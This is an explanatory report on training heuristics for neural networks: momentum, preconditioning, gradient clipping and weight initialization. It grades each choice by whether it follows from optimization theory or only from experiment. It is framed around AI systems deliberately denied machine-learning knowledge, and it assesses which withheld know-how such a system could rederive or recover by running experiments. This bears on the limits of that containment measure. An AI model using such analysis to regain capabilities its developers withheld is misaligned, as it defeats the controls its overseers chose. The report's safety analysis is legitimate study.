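# Optimizer and hyperparameter heuristics in neural network training: what follows from numerical optimization and what is known only from experiment

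## Why the question arises, and the basics of optimization it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function fit a body of data. People who train large networks follow a recipe that sets how large the random starting weights are, how the network keeps the signals between its layers on a steady scale, what rule changes the weights at each step, how large the steps are over the course of the run, and how these settings change when the network grows. Some parts of the recipe come from numerical optimization, the branch of mathematics for finding the minimum of a function by computer, and others are heuristics that practitioners adopted because training went better with them.

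The distinction between choices that follow from numerical optimization and those known only from experiment matters to anyone who wants an AI system that does mathematics and science but cannot help to improve AI. The obvious way to get one is to leave writing about machine learning out of its training data. Its developers can hardly leave out optimization as well, since engineers, statisticians and physicists use the same theory every day. The system could therefore still work out the choices that follow from optimization, but it would not know those found only by experiment, at least until it could run experiments of its own. In this report, a restricted system is an AI system whose developers withhold machine learning from it but leave it general mathematics and science.

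Two published proposals come close to this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a model trained purely on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger had a different motive, which was that a model that never learns to model people should be less able to deceive them. He did not propose withholding machine learning, and he warned that the technology such a model produced could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned, that is, to pursue the aims its makers intend. A 2023 forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes removing machine-learning papers from language models' training text. That rule would still leave in textbooks on numerical analysis, which may contain the same formulas as the papers it removes.

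### From the loss to a step

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network fits the data. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over all positions in the text. We write the loss as L(w), where w stands for all the weights.

The gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a step the other way:

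w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size. It is the only number the user must set in this method, and much of the recipe is for choosing it.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, which is too much computation for each step of a large run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of seven billion weights that trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in a single pass. Computing one exact gradient would have taken that entire pass. The run instead used stochastic gradients, each computed on a batch of about 4.2 million tokens, which allowed some 1.4 million steps on the same data. If the batch is a random sample, its gradient equals the exact one on average, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the batch size.

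The gradient gives the slope at the current weights and no information on how far that slope continues. For that one needs the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives. Near the current weights the loss changes with a small step d roughly as

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ dᵀHd.

The eigenvectors of H are directions that can be analyzed separately, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. When all the eigenvalues are positive, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, κ, which measures how unevenly the loss curves. For seven billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, so practical methods use gradients and summaries of the Hessian that take little computation.

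### A quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1

Most of what optimization theory has to offer here already shows up in two dimensions. Take the loss

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²),

a long narrow valley with its lowest point at the origin. Its sharpness is 100 and so is its condition number. The gradient is (100x, y), and one step of gradient descent therefore multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. The two coordinates never interact. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, uses the fact that any quadratic of this bowl-shaped kind comes apart in the same way once one turns the axes to line up with the eigenvectors, so the example loses little by being small.

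The steep direction limits the learning rate η. Each step multiplies the error in x by 1 − 100η, so the error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/100. At η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, so each step moves x to the opposite side of the valley and 10% further from the minimum. After fifty steps, x is more than a hundred times as far from the minimum as at the start. For a general quadratic, η must be below 2 divided by the sharpness.

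That ceiling slows progress in the shallow direction. Suppose η = 0.01 and the search starts at (1, 1). The first step takes x to zero exactly and removes 99 percent of the loss. After that, only y remains, and it shrinks by one percent a step. A larger η speeds up y and slows down x. The best compromise makes both shrink equally fast, which happens when 100η − 1 = 1 − η. This gives η = 2/101, or about 0.0198, which is within one percent of the rate above which the method diverges. Each step then multiplies the size of the error by 99/101, or about 0.98. With condition number κ, the factor is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ.

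### Momentum

Boris Polyak published a remedy in 1964. His method keeps a running sum z of past gradients, in which older ones fade by a factor β at each step, and moves along the sum:

z ← βz + ∇L(w)
w ← w − ηz

Momentum is usually pictured as a heavy ball rolling down the valley. Gradients across the valley alternate in sign and largely cancel in z, while those along the floor keep the same sign and add up. If the gradient stayed constant, z would settle at 1/(1 − β) times the gradient, and the method would act like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/(1 − β). Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call this the "effective learning rate". With β = 0.9 it is ten times η, so changing β while keeping η fixed also changes the step size.

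The best pair of settings for a quadratic, with smallest curvature λ₁ and largest λₙ, is

η = (2/(√λ₁ + √λₙ))² and β = ((√λₙ − √λ₁)/(√λₙ + √λ₁))².

For the example, this gives η = 4/121, about 0.033, and β = 81/121, about 0.67. In the long run, each step then multiplies the error by 9/11, about 0.82. This learning rate can exceed the old ceiling of 0.02 because momentum raises the ceiling to (2 + 2β)/λₙ, here about 0.0334. The best learning rate is again just below the ceiling.

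| Method on the example | Factor on the error in x | Factor on the error in y | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.021 | −1.1 | 0.979 | diverges |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | about 230 |
| Gradient descent, η = 2/101 | −0.98 | 0.98 | about 115 |
| Momentum, η = 4/121, β = 81/121 | 0.82 in size | 0.82 in size | about 12, after the first steps |

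The general factor with momentum is (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), so the number of steps grows with the square root of κ. Momentum therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of ten at κ = 100 and a factor of a thousand at κ = 1,000,000. Yurii Nesterov later proved a lower bound implying that methods that only combine past gradients cannot do essentially better on the worst problems of this kind. Goh calls momentum optimal "in a certain very narrow and technical sense".

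None of this involves neural networks. A post in the ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog series, credits Polyak with momentum and traces its origins to an earlier procedure, which Frankel developed in the 1950s for solving systems of linear equations. A restricted system that covered an ordinary course in numerical analysis would already include momentum.

The formulas don't give the value of β for a real network, because they depend on λ₁ and λₙ, which nobody knows in advance. Goh reduces them to a rule of thumb for badly conditioned problems, which is to set β as close to 1 as possible and then look for the highest learning rate that still converges. With stochastic gradients, the square-root gain applies only to the error left over from the starting point, not to the error that noise keeps adding, so momentum helps most when batches are large.

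### Preconditioning

Momentum takes the valley as it is. One can also change its shape. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before the step,

w ← w − ηP∇L(w),

and a well-chosen P makes the problem behave as if its curvature were more even. In the example, let P divide the first component of the gradient by 100 and leave the second alone. The valley becomes a round bowl with κ = 1, and a single step with η = 1 lands on the minimum. The ideal choice on a quadratic is the inverse of the Hessian, which gives Newton's method, and for a large network it is as far out of reach as the Hessian itself.

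The cheap substitute is a diagonal P, which gives each weight its own scale factor and stores only one number per weight. How much it helps depends on which way the valley runs. Turn the example by 45 degrees and its Hessian becomes

[50.5 49.5]
[49.5 50.5]

The eigenvalues are still 100 and 1, but the two diagonal entries are now equal, so rescaling each coordinate by its own curvature leaves κ at 100. Only a P that also rotates the coordinates can reduce κ. General theory provides both kinds of preconditioner and the reason to use them, but it can't determine which kind suits a neural network, because that depends on how the valleys of real losses are oriented relative to the weight axes.

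A real loss also differs from the example in that its Hessian changes as the weights change and usually has some negative eigenvalues. The developer also needs the network to do well on new data, which the lowest training loss doesn't guarantee. Goh shows this for linear regression. Gradient descent fits the directions of high curvature first, where noise in the data does the least harm. Stopping early therefore leaves the part of the fit most prone to noise unfinished, which has much the same effect as Tikhonov regularization, a standard way of penalizing large coefficients. So even on a quadratic, the method that reaches the minimum fastest may not give the best model.

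### A recipe to sort

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) sets out a complete short recipe for language models of up to about 1.5 billion weights. It comes from Marin, an open project for training such models, and rests on "best practices shared publicly and found internally". Its settings are these:

- Initial weights: random, with a variance inversely proportional to the width of the network (the number of values that each layer passes on for each token).
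- Update rule: AdamW, which combines momentum with a separate scale factor for each weight.
- Constants of the update rule: β₁ = 0.9 for the average of past gradients, β₂ = 0.95 for the average of their squares, and ε = 10⁻⁸ to prevent division by zero.
- Weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each update: 0.1 by default, tuned in some runs.
- Gradient clipping: if the length of the gradient exceeds 1, scale it back to 1.
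- Peak learning rate: tuned afresh for every experiment.
- Warmup, the rise of the learning rate to its peak: the first 1 percent of training.
- Decay: down to zero by the end of training, along a cosine curve.

Olmo 3 illustrates normalization and the role of batch size. Ettinger and colleagues divide the outputs of each layer's components by their root mean square. They also normalize the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to determine how much weight each earlier token gets. The learning rate for their model with 7 billion weights peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁴ after 2,000 steps, then falls to a tenth of that. They doubled the peak for the model with 32 billion weights, a choice they call unintuitive and explain partly by its batch, which is twice as large as the smaller model's.

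Other teams keep some of these numbers and change others. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* uses the same β₁, β₂, weight decay and clipping, but it holds the learning rate constant after warmup and then lowers it linearly to zero over the last tenth of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also uses AdamW with the same constants, but its main experiments initialize weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every model size, whereas the Marin recipe reduces the standard deviation as the network widens. Teams copy what has worked for others, so their agreement on β₂ = 0.95 is weak evidence that anyone could have derived the number.

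This report covers the settings in the order someone preparing a run has to choose them. It sorts them by whether each choice follows from general theory alone, follows from theory together with some fact about neural networks, or is known only from training runs. It then covers how much of this knowledge a restricted system could recover for itself, and which texts its developers would have to withhold.

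## How to tell a derivation from an explanation found afterwards

Some theory now exists for almost every setting in the Marin recipe. Often the theory appeared years after people started using the setting, and its author already knew which answer the mathematics had to reach. Judging whether someone without that knowledge would have chosen the same setting requires looking at how the theory was developed as well as what it proves.

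Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, distinguish two ways to use optimization theory. One is to take an optimizer that already works and try to prove that it converges. The other is to take a large family of methods, derive an upper bound on the error of each, and pick the method with the lowest bound. AdaGrad, the forerunner of Adam and AdamW, was found the second way. Only results found this way are direct evidence of what a person could find with theory alone.

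### Four tests and three grades

Four questions help to sort a heuristic:

1. Did the derivation come before the practice? If so, someone reached the choice without knowing that it worked for networks. Momentum passes, since Polyak published it in 1964 for functions in general.
2. Does the derivation use premises about neural networks? Some premises are cheap, such as the fact that a network multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Others are expensive, such as a pattern in the curvature that nobody could see without training networks and measuring it.
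3. Did the theory predict a direction or a number that someone then checked? "Take smaller steps when the batch shrinks" would be a direction, and "set β₂ to 0.95" a number.
4. Do the premises hold when someone measures them on real networks?

The second question separates general results from conditional ones. A choice is a general result if it follows from optimization or numerical analysis alone. It is a conditional result if deriving it also requires a fact about neural networks, and that fact has to be true. A choice known only from training runs is an empirical rule.

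The first and third questions determine whether a derivation should count. It counts if it came before the practice, or if it came later and then correctly predicted something new. Otherwise it is a post-hoc explanation, and the practice remains an empirical rule however good the proof is. Parts of a single heuristic can also have different grades, most often because the form of the rule comes from theory and the number in it comes from experiment.

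In the first test, an early derivation proves that the choice was derivable, but a late one doesn't prove that it wasn't. Trying a setting may take an afternoon, while proving something about it may take years, so practice would often have come first even where theory was enough. "Empirical rule" therefore means that nobody has shown the choice to be derivable. Developers of a restricted system would be too confident if they took it to mean that the choice can't be derived.

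### Why a late explanation is weak evidence

Someone who explains a known success can choose the assumptions, and usually several sets of assumptions lead to the same conclusion. If rival theories all imply a fact that everyone already knew, that fact isn't evidence for one theory over the others.

Two theorems about Adam, the update rule from which AdamW inherits its constants β₁ and β₂, reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. In 2018 Reddi and colleagues proved that for any pair with β₁ below the square root of β₂, there is a problem on which Adam settles at the wrong point. The usual pair for language models, 0.9 and 0.95, meets that condition, yet Adam trains them well. Yushun Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, attributes the conflict to the order in which the constants and the problem are chosen. Reddi and colleagues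 fix the constants first and then construct a problem with enough batches to make Adam fail. Zhang fixes the problem first and proves that Adam gets close to a point of zero gradient if β₂ is close enough to 1. Both theorems are correct, so people can cite Zhang's to explain Adam's success, but they could have cited the earlier one if Adam had failed in practice.

Zhang's theorem does go beyond the known outcome, because it implies that smaller batches need a larger β₂. Zhang found this trend when training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cites other studies in which language models trained better when β₂ was raised for smaller batches. These results confirm the direction of the effect, but the theorem doesn't give a usable value for β₂. Its guarantee requires 1 − β₂ to be below some constant divided by n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the data. For Olmo 3, which has 1.4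 million batches, n⁵ is about 5 × 10³⁰, whereas language models train well with 1 − β₂ at 0.05.

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) gives a similar example. Muon, a recent update rule, turns the momentum for each weight matrix into a nearly orthogonal matrix, using an approximation to save time. Shulgin analyzed Muon after it was in use and predicted that a cruder approximation calls for smaller steps. Training runs with NanoGPT, a small language model, confirmed this. An independent test would be stronger evidence, since Shulgin both derived and tested the prediction, but the result is still more than an after-the-fact explanation of why Muon works.

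### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017, researchers argued openly about the gap between practice and theory. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won an award for one of their older papers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes the main charge from Rahimi's acceptance speech: "Machine learning has become alchemy." Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains this as a complaint about tricks that work well but are very poorly understood.

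LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that in the history of technology the artifact has almost always come before the theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complex ones only once they matter in practice. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. By his account, the field had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that their training would converge, even though it worked.

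In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed the field up. He saw the problem as one of teaching, because experts talk about entire models and seldom about small building blocks, so a newcomer can't see why anything works. He wrote that LeCun was probably so good at building models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. Rahimi wanted people with that experience to pass on their intuition as simple experiments and theorems. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigor they mostly meant better experiments, and that "because it worked" is "a justification of last resort".

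The two sides hardly disagreed that many techniques came into use before anyone could explain them, which is the fact that matters for the grading. The argument continues, and Kolter (2024) billed his conference keynote, *Is this really science?*, as "a lukewarm defense of alchemy". Rahimi's description of the newcomer also fits a restricted system fairly well. Some of what experts know comes from their own runs and may never have been written down. If so, an ordinary language model wouldn't have learned it from papers either.

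According to the addendum, practitioners adjust the design of a network until gradient descent or Adam can train it. Because they selected the networks to suit these optimizers, a new optimizer that lowers the training loss faster may do worse on new data. If this is right, a derivation of Adam from general properties of loss functions would leave out part of the reason for its success. The derivation would also have to assume today's network designs, which came from many experiments.

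Later accounts differ in how much credit they give to theory. In the theory survey *Optimization for deep learning*, Sun (2019) says that theory has "greatly helped" the design of algorithms, with initialization schemes, batch normalization and Adam as examples, but that it is still far from predicting how well an algorithm will perform. Shulgin writes that people often introduce a method to solve an immediate problem and that the theory "usually comes later".

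These statements are compatible because a theory can suggest a technique without establishing that it will help. Batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, is on Sun's list of successes. Rahimi and Recht say that they don't understand it and that it works amazingly well. In the grading, a suggestion from theory doesn't count as a derivation, because someone still had to train a network to find out whether the technique helped.

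### Measuring the premises

Most proofs that an optimizer converges assume that the loss is convex or smooth. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes, so every local minimum is also a global one. Smooth here means that the gradient changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance moved, which also bounds the sharpness. Sun points out that for neural networks no such constant exists over the entire space of weights.

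That alone doesn't make the proofs useless, because their inequalities typically have to hold only at the points the optimizer visits. Tran and colleagues measured the inequalities along actual training runs. They first tested problems known to be convex, including logistic regression (a standard statistical model for predicting categories), and their measurements behaved as the theory requires. Then they trained an image network, ResNet-18, on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. They also trained two language models, BERT (110 million weights) and GPT-2 (124 million). They trained each network with AdamW and, separately, with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum.

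Their first measure compares the loss at one step with the tangent plane at the next, which tests for convexity over very short distances. The second, the convexity ratio, covers the entire run:

Σ ∇L(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) / Σ (L(wₜ) − L(w*))

Here wₜ are the weights at step t, and w* is the point where an earlier run ended. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. If it is some smaller positive number K, the usual convex proof still works, but the bound on the error becomes 1/K times as large. If it is negative, the steps on the whole point away from w* and the proof fails.

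| Network and data | Between successive steps | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | convex on average | above 0.5 |
| BERT | shifts between convex and non-convex | above 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | non-convex | negative |
| GPT-2 | convex on average | negative |

The negative ratios for GPT-2 show that its loss is not convex, because a convex function satisfies the inequality for every choice of w*. The standard convex proof therefore can't explain why GPT-2 trains. The ratios don't show that methods from convex theory fail on GPT-2, which trained successfully in these same experiments, or that the run moved away from its own end point. Swapping two units of a layer together with their weights gives a different point with exactly the same loss, so a network has many equivalent end points, and the earlier run may have reached another.

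A theory with a false premise can also predict well. The section on decay schedules describes a bound from convex theory that closely matches the loss curves of language models. A restricted system could derive that bound, but would have no good reason to trust it until it had trained a model.

To test proofs that assume smoothness but not convexity, Tran and colleagues measured the update correlation, which is the product of the step just taken and the gradient at the new point, computed on a fresh batch. A negative value means that the loss would keep falling if the optimizer went further in the same direction. They argue that the usual proofs imply negative values on average, but they found positive values in almost every network. The exception was GPT-2 on one text dataset, where the value became positive when they shuffled the data.

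They conclude that the usual argument is in trouble, which seems to me too strong a reading for plain gradient descent.

The valley from the previous section is a counterexample. Start at (1, 1) with the best learning rate, 2/101. The step overshoots the valley floor, so the update correlation is positive, at about 194, but the loss still falls from 50.5 to about 48.5. Classical theory guarantees this decrease because the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Positive values are therefore evidence against proofs that require steps too short to overshoot, but not against smoothness itself. Tran and colleagues suggest that the optimizer may be bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine.

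### Gradient clipping as a test case

The Marin recipe and SmolLM3 clip gradients to a maximum norm of 1. Clipping at a threshold c replaces any gradient g whose norm exceeds c with c·g/‖g‖.

The idea of ignoring the gradient's length predates its use in deep learning. Subgradient methods, which date from the 1960s and minimize functions with kinks, often divide the gradient by its length and take a step of a prescribed size. A function such as |x| is equally steep everywhere except at the minimum, so its steepness doesn't indicate how far away the minimum is. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) shows that clipping and a common form of normalized gradient descent are nearly the same method, because with matching settings their step sizes differ by at most a factor of two.

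Clipping entered deep learning through recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at every step. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) credits Tomas Mikolov with proposing it in 2012. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gave a reason for it that year. The simplest recurrent network multiplies its state by a single weight w at each step, so a starting state x₀ becomes x₀wᵗ after t steps. The derivative of that state with respect to w is t·x₀wᵗ⁻¹. For t = 50 and x₀ = 1, the derivative is about 0.3 at w = 0.9 and about 5,300 at w = 1.1. The second derivative, t(t − 1)·x₀wᵗ⁻², also grows sharply, from about 16 to about 240,000.

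Pascanu and colleagues conjectured that, in general, the curvature explodes where the gradient does. The loss then has a steep wall, and an ordinary step taken there throws the weights far from the region the optimizer had been exploring. Limiting the length of the step keeps them nearby.

Seven years later, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They measured gradients and curvature while training a recurrent language model and found that the two rose and fell together. Their condition, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, requires the largest curvature in absolute value, ‖H‖, to satisfy

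‖H‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇L(w)‖,

where L₀ and L₁ are constants. With L₁ = 0 this is ordinary smoothness.

Clipping follows from the condition in a few lines. A safe learning rate is roughly 1 divided by the curvature, which here gives 1/(L₀ + L₁‖g‖). When the gradient is small, this is about 1/L₀, a fixed learning rate. When the gradient is large, it is about 1/(L₁‖g‖), so the step has length of about 1/L₁ regardless of the gradient's size. A fixed learning rate of 1/L₀ with clipping at c = L₀/L₁ does the same in both cases. *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) states a convergence theorem with these settings.

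Clipping can greatly speed up the minimization of the function ½(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). The function's curvature never exceeds 1 plus the size of its gradient, so L₀ = L₁ = 1, and the formulas give a learning rate of 1 and a threshold of 1. Suppose the optimizer starts at x = 10.5, where the gradient is about 18,000. Without clipping, a learning rate above 0.0012 makes the first step land further from the minimum than it started, and at 0.0012 every tenfold reduction of the error near the minimum takes about 2,000 steps. With clipping, ten steps of length 1 lead to x = 0.5, and two ordinary steps then come within 0.00001 of the minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that the advantage over a fixed learning rate has no upper limit, because it grows with the product of L₁ and the largest gradient that the optimizer might encounter.

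Gradient clipping passes the first test, since optimizers took steps of prescribed length long before anyone clipped a network's gradient. The second test requires knowing that a network's curvature rises with its gradient. A mathematician could derive this for recurrent networks from the repeated multiplication, but for other networks it has to be measured. Shulgin found that a version of the condition with separate constants for each layer fits NanoGPT runs much better than constant smoothness does.

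The 2019 theory does less well on the third test. Zhang and colleagues observe that it agrees with the greater benefit of clipping for language models than for image models, but they describe that difference as already known. A rival explanation is that clipping limits the damage from rare batches with very large gradient errors. If so, clipping should not help when gradients are exact, whereas the theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers exact gradients too. The theorem also concerns plain gradient descent, while current recipes clip gradients before passing them to AdamW. Multiplying all the gradients by the same number hardly changes AdamW's steps.

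The older methods and the measured link between gradient and curvature therefore make clipping a conditional result. The threshold of 1.0 is an empirical rule. It can't follow from the formula L₀/L₁ alone, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies L₀ by ten and leaves L₁ unchanged, which makes the right threshold ten times as large. Shulgin's fits for several layers of NanoGPT put L₀ near zero, which would imply shortening practically every step, although he measured lengths differently and for another optimizer. According to *Learning Over Long Time Lags*, Pascanu and colleagues chose their threshold by heuristics, and training wasn't very sensitive to it. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) still describes choosing the threshold from theory as a goal researchers are pursuing. A restricted system that knew to clip could probably find a workable value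 in a few short runs.

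## Setting the initial weights

Training cannot start with all the weights at zero. Units in the same layer that start out identical receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the layer acts as a single unit. Thimm and Fiesler, in *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, credit Rumelhart and colleagues with the solution of drawing the weights at random. The distribution can have a mean of zero, but its variance must still be chosen, and in a deep network a poor choice can stop training altogether.

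### The variance of a weighted sum

A unit takes n inputs, forms the sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and passes φ(y) to the next layer, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. If the weights are independent of the inputs and of each other and have mean zero, the cross terms average out, and the mean squares of the n products simply add up:

E[y²] = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

If we ignore the activation function φ, each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by n·Var(w), so L layers multiply it by (n·Var(w))^L. The signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless n·Var(w) is close to 1. Setting Var(w) = 1/n keeps the signal steady for an activation function such as tanh, which hardly changes small inputs. Sun traces this rule to *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998).

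The scaling was older than that paper. Thimm and Fiesler's earlier survey lists several researchers who drew weights from an interval with a width proportional to 1/√n, which makes the variance proportional to 1/n. Bottou, one of these researchers, gave no theoretical reason for the dependence on n. Boers and Kuiper reported only that their interval worked best on their speech data. Śmieja derived his from a geometric argument and ran no experiments to check it.

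Practitioners then ignored the 1998 initialization for years. AlexNet, the 2012 image network that made deep learning famous, used initial weights drawn with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. Chintala (2014) retrained it with the 1998 initialization and reached the same error within 50 epochs (passes through the data). He could also remove the network's normalization layers without losing accuracy.

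### The backward pass and the factor of 2

Gradients travel through the same matrices in the opposite direction, so the sum runs over the units a layer feeds into and not over those that feed it. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wrote down both conditions. The forward pass requires Var(w) = 1/n_in and the backward pass Var(w) = 1/n_out. As a compromise they proposed

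Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

This derivation also shows the flaw in the usual practice of drawing weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. A uniform distribution from −a to a has variance a²/3, so this practice gives n·Var(w) = 1/3. The variance scales correctly with n, but the constant is wrong, and five layers reduce the mean square by a factor of 243. Bradley had already measured shrinking gradients in 2009, before this derivation, but he did so in newly initialized networks, which required no training.

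The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, y), which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Since y is equally likely to be positive or negative, ReLU halves the mean square, and each layer multiplies it by ½·n·Var(w). *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) sets Var(w) = 2/n to make this factor 1. With Var(w) = 1/n, the mean square halves at every layer. After 50 layers it has shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁰, and the size of the signal, its square root, by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

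| Variance of each weight | Factor on the mean square per ReLU layer | Size of the signal after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(3n), the older habit | 1/6 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1/n | 1/2 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2/n | 1 | 1 |
| 3/n | 3/2 | 25,000 |

Kaiming He and colleagues compared their rule with Glorot and Bengio's at three depths. With 14 layers, the final error was nearly the same, 33.8 percent with their rule and 33.9 percent with the older one. With 22 layers, both networks trained, but the one using their rule began to improve sooner. With 30 layers, only the network using their rule trained. By their formula, the older rule shrinks the signal by a factor of about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. The formula doesn't give the amount of shrinkage at which training fails, so that had to be found by experiment.

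The factor of 2 does well on the tests from the previous section, and it was derived before it was used in practice. Before 2015, the team behind the VGG image networks got its deeper models to train by first training a shallower one and copying its weights. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the gradient in one VGG model about 17,000-fold, which may be why such models stalled. The assumptions about the weights also hold at the start, because the weights are drawn independently. Glorot and Bengio point out that these assumptions fail once training begins, because the weights then depend on the data.

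Deriving variance-preserving initialization takes only elementary probability, but it assumes an architecture made of layers of weighted sums with a known function between them. The result is therefore conditional, though anyone can check the premise by reading the network's definition. Even so, people did not find it quickly. The step that extends it to ReLU is one line long, but Sun notes that Glorot, who helped to popularize ReLU, did not apply his own principle to it.

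The formulas set only the average over random draws. Sun reports Hanin and Rolnick's result that fluctuations from layer to layer grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. For 50 layers of width 5,000, that ratio is 0.01 and the effect is negligible.

### What a bad start looks like

When the weights are too small, the loss barely moves and the gradients in the early layers are close to zero, as in the 30-layer run. When they are too large, the outputs can overflow. Kaiming He and colleagues faced this risk because their pixel values went up to 128, so they set the standard deviations of the last three layers by hand to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001, well below what their own formula gives. In networks with a single hidden layer, Thimm and Fiesler found that weights below the best size only slowed training somewhat, and that training failed to converge only when the weights were above that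 size.

A long plateau is harder to interpret. Glorot and Bengio trained networks with the sigmoid, an activation function that maps any input to between 0 and 1. With four hidden layers, the outputs of the top one soon fell to 0, where the sigmoid is flat and passes back almost no gradient. That layer began to recover only around epoch 100, and in networks with five hidden layers it never recovered. Glorot and Bengio attributed this to the combination of random weights and the sigmoid, so changing the variance of the weights alone might not have helped.

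Many faults in the initial weights are visible before training. An untrained language model should give every token about the same probability, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 means a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A much higher loss at step zero suggests that the output weights are too large. One forward and one backward pass also show the size of the signal and of the gradient at every layer. Mishkin and Matas based an initialization method on this kind of check. As Sun describes it, the method passes a batch through the network and rescales each layer's weights until its outputs have variance 1. A restricted system could do the same to keep signals steady, without deriving a formula.

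### Orthogonal matrices

Initial weights can preserve the average size of a signal while stretching some directions and shrinking others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no activation function, whose layers together act as a product of matrices. Gaussian matrices with variance 1/n preserve the length of a typical vector, but a product of many of them stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks nearly all the others, so most of the error signal is lost on its way back to the early layers. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, preserve every length exactly, and so does their product. The corresponding property in a nonlinear network is dynamical isometry, which means that nearly all the singular values (stretching factors) of the matrix of derivatives from input to output are close to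 the same constant.

Saxe and colleagues had first solved the equations of learning for these linear networks and found that, from certain starting weights, including random orthogonal matrices, the number of steps need not keep growing with depth. On MNIST, with layers 1,000 units wide, training time grew with depth under the scaled random initialization but stayed flat under the orthogonal one. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) later supplied a proof.

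They also predicted that the advantage would grow with depth in nonlinear networks, but this has held up less well. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) describes the results of simply switching to orthogonal weights as mixed. According to Sun, later theory showed that sigmoid-type networks also need the right variances and input scale. With these chosen carefully, Xiao and colleagues trained a 10,000-layer convolutional network without normalization, though its test accuracy fell short of the best.

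For orthogonal initialization, theory clearly came before experiment, though the result holds only under certain conditions. The Marin recipe, however, specifies only a variance. A restricted system might well choose orthogonal matrices on theoretical grounds, but the choice would probably make little difference.

### Order and chaos

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, followed two inputs at once through a very wide random network. Write the variance of the weights as σ²/n. The behavior then depends on one number,

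χ = σ² · E[φ′(y)²],

which is also the factor by which each layer multiplies the mean square of the gradient on its way back. If χ is below 1, any two inputs look more and more alike as they pass through the layers, and the gradients vanish. If χ is above 1, nearly identical inputs drift apart and the gradients explode. The boundary, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos.

Both variance rules lie on the critical line, where σ² times the mean of φ′² equals 1. For tanh and small signals, φ′ is about 1, which gives σ² = 1 and Le Cun's rule. For ReLU, φ′ is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives σ² = 2, the value He and colleagues chose. Schoenholz and colleagues' full theory excludes ReLU, however. Both rules were already in use by 2016, so the theory explains them after the fact.

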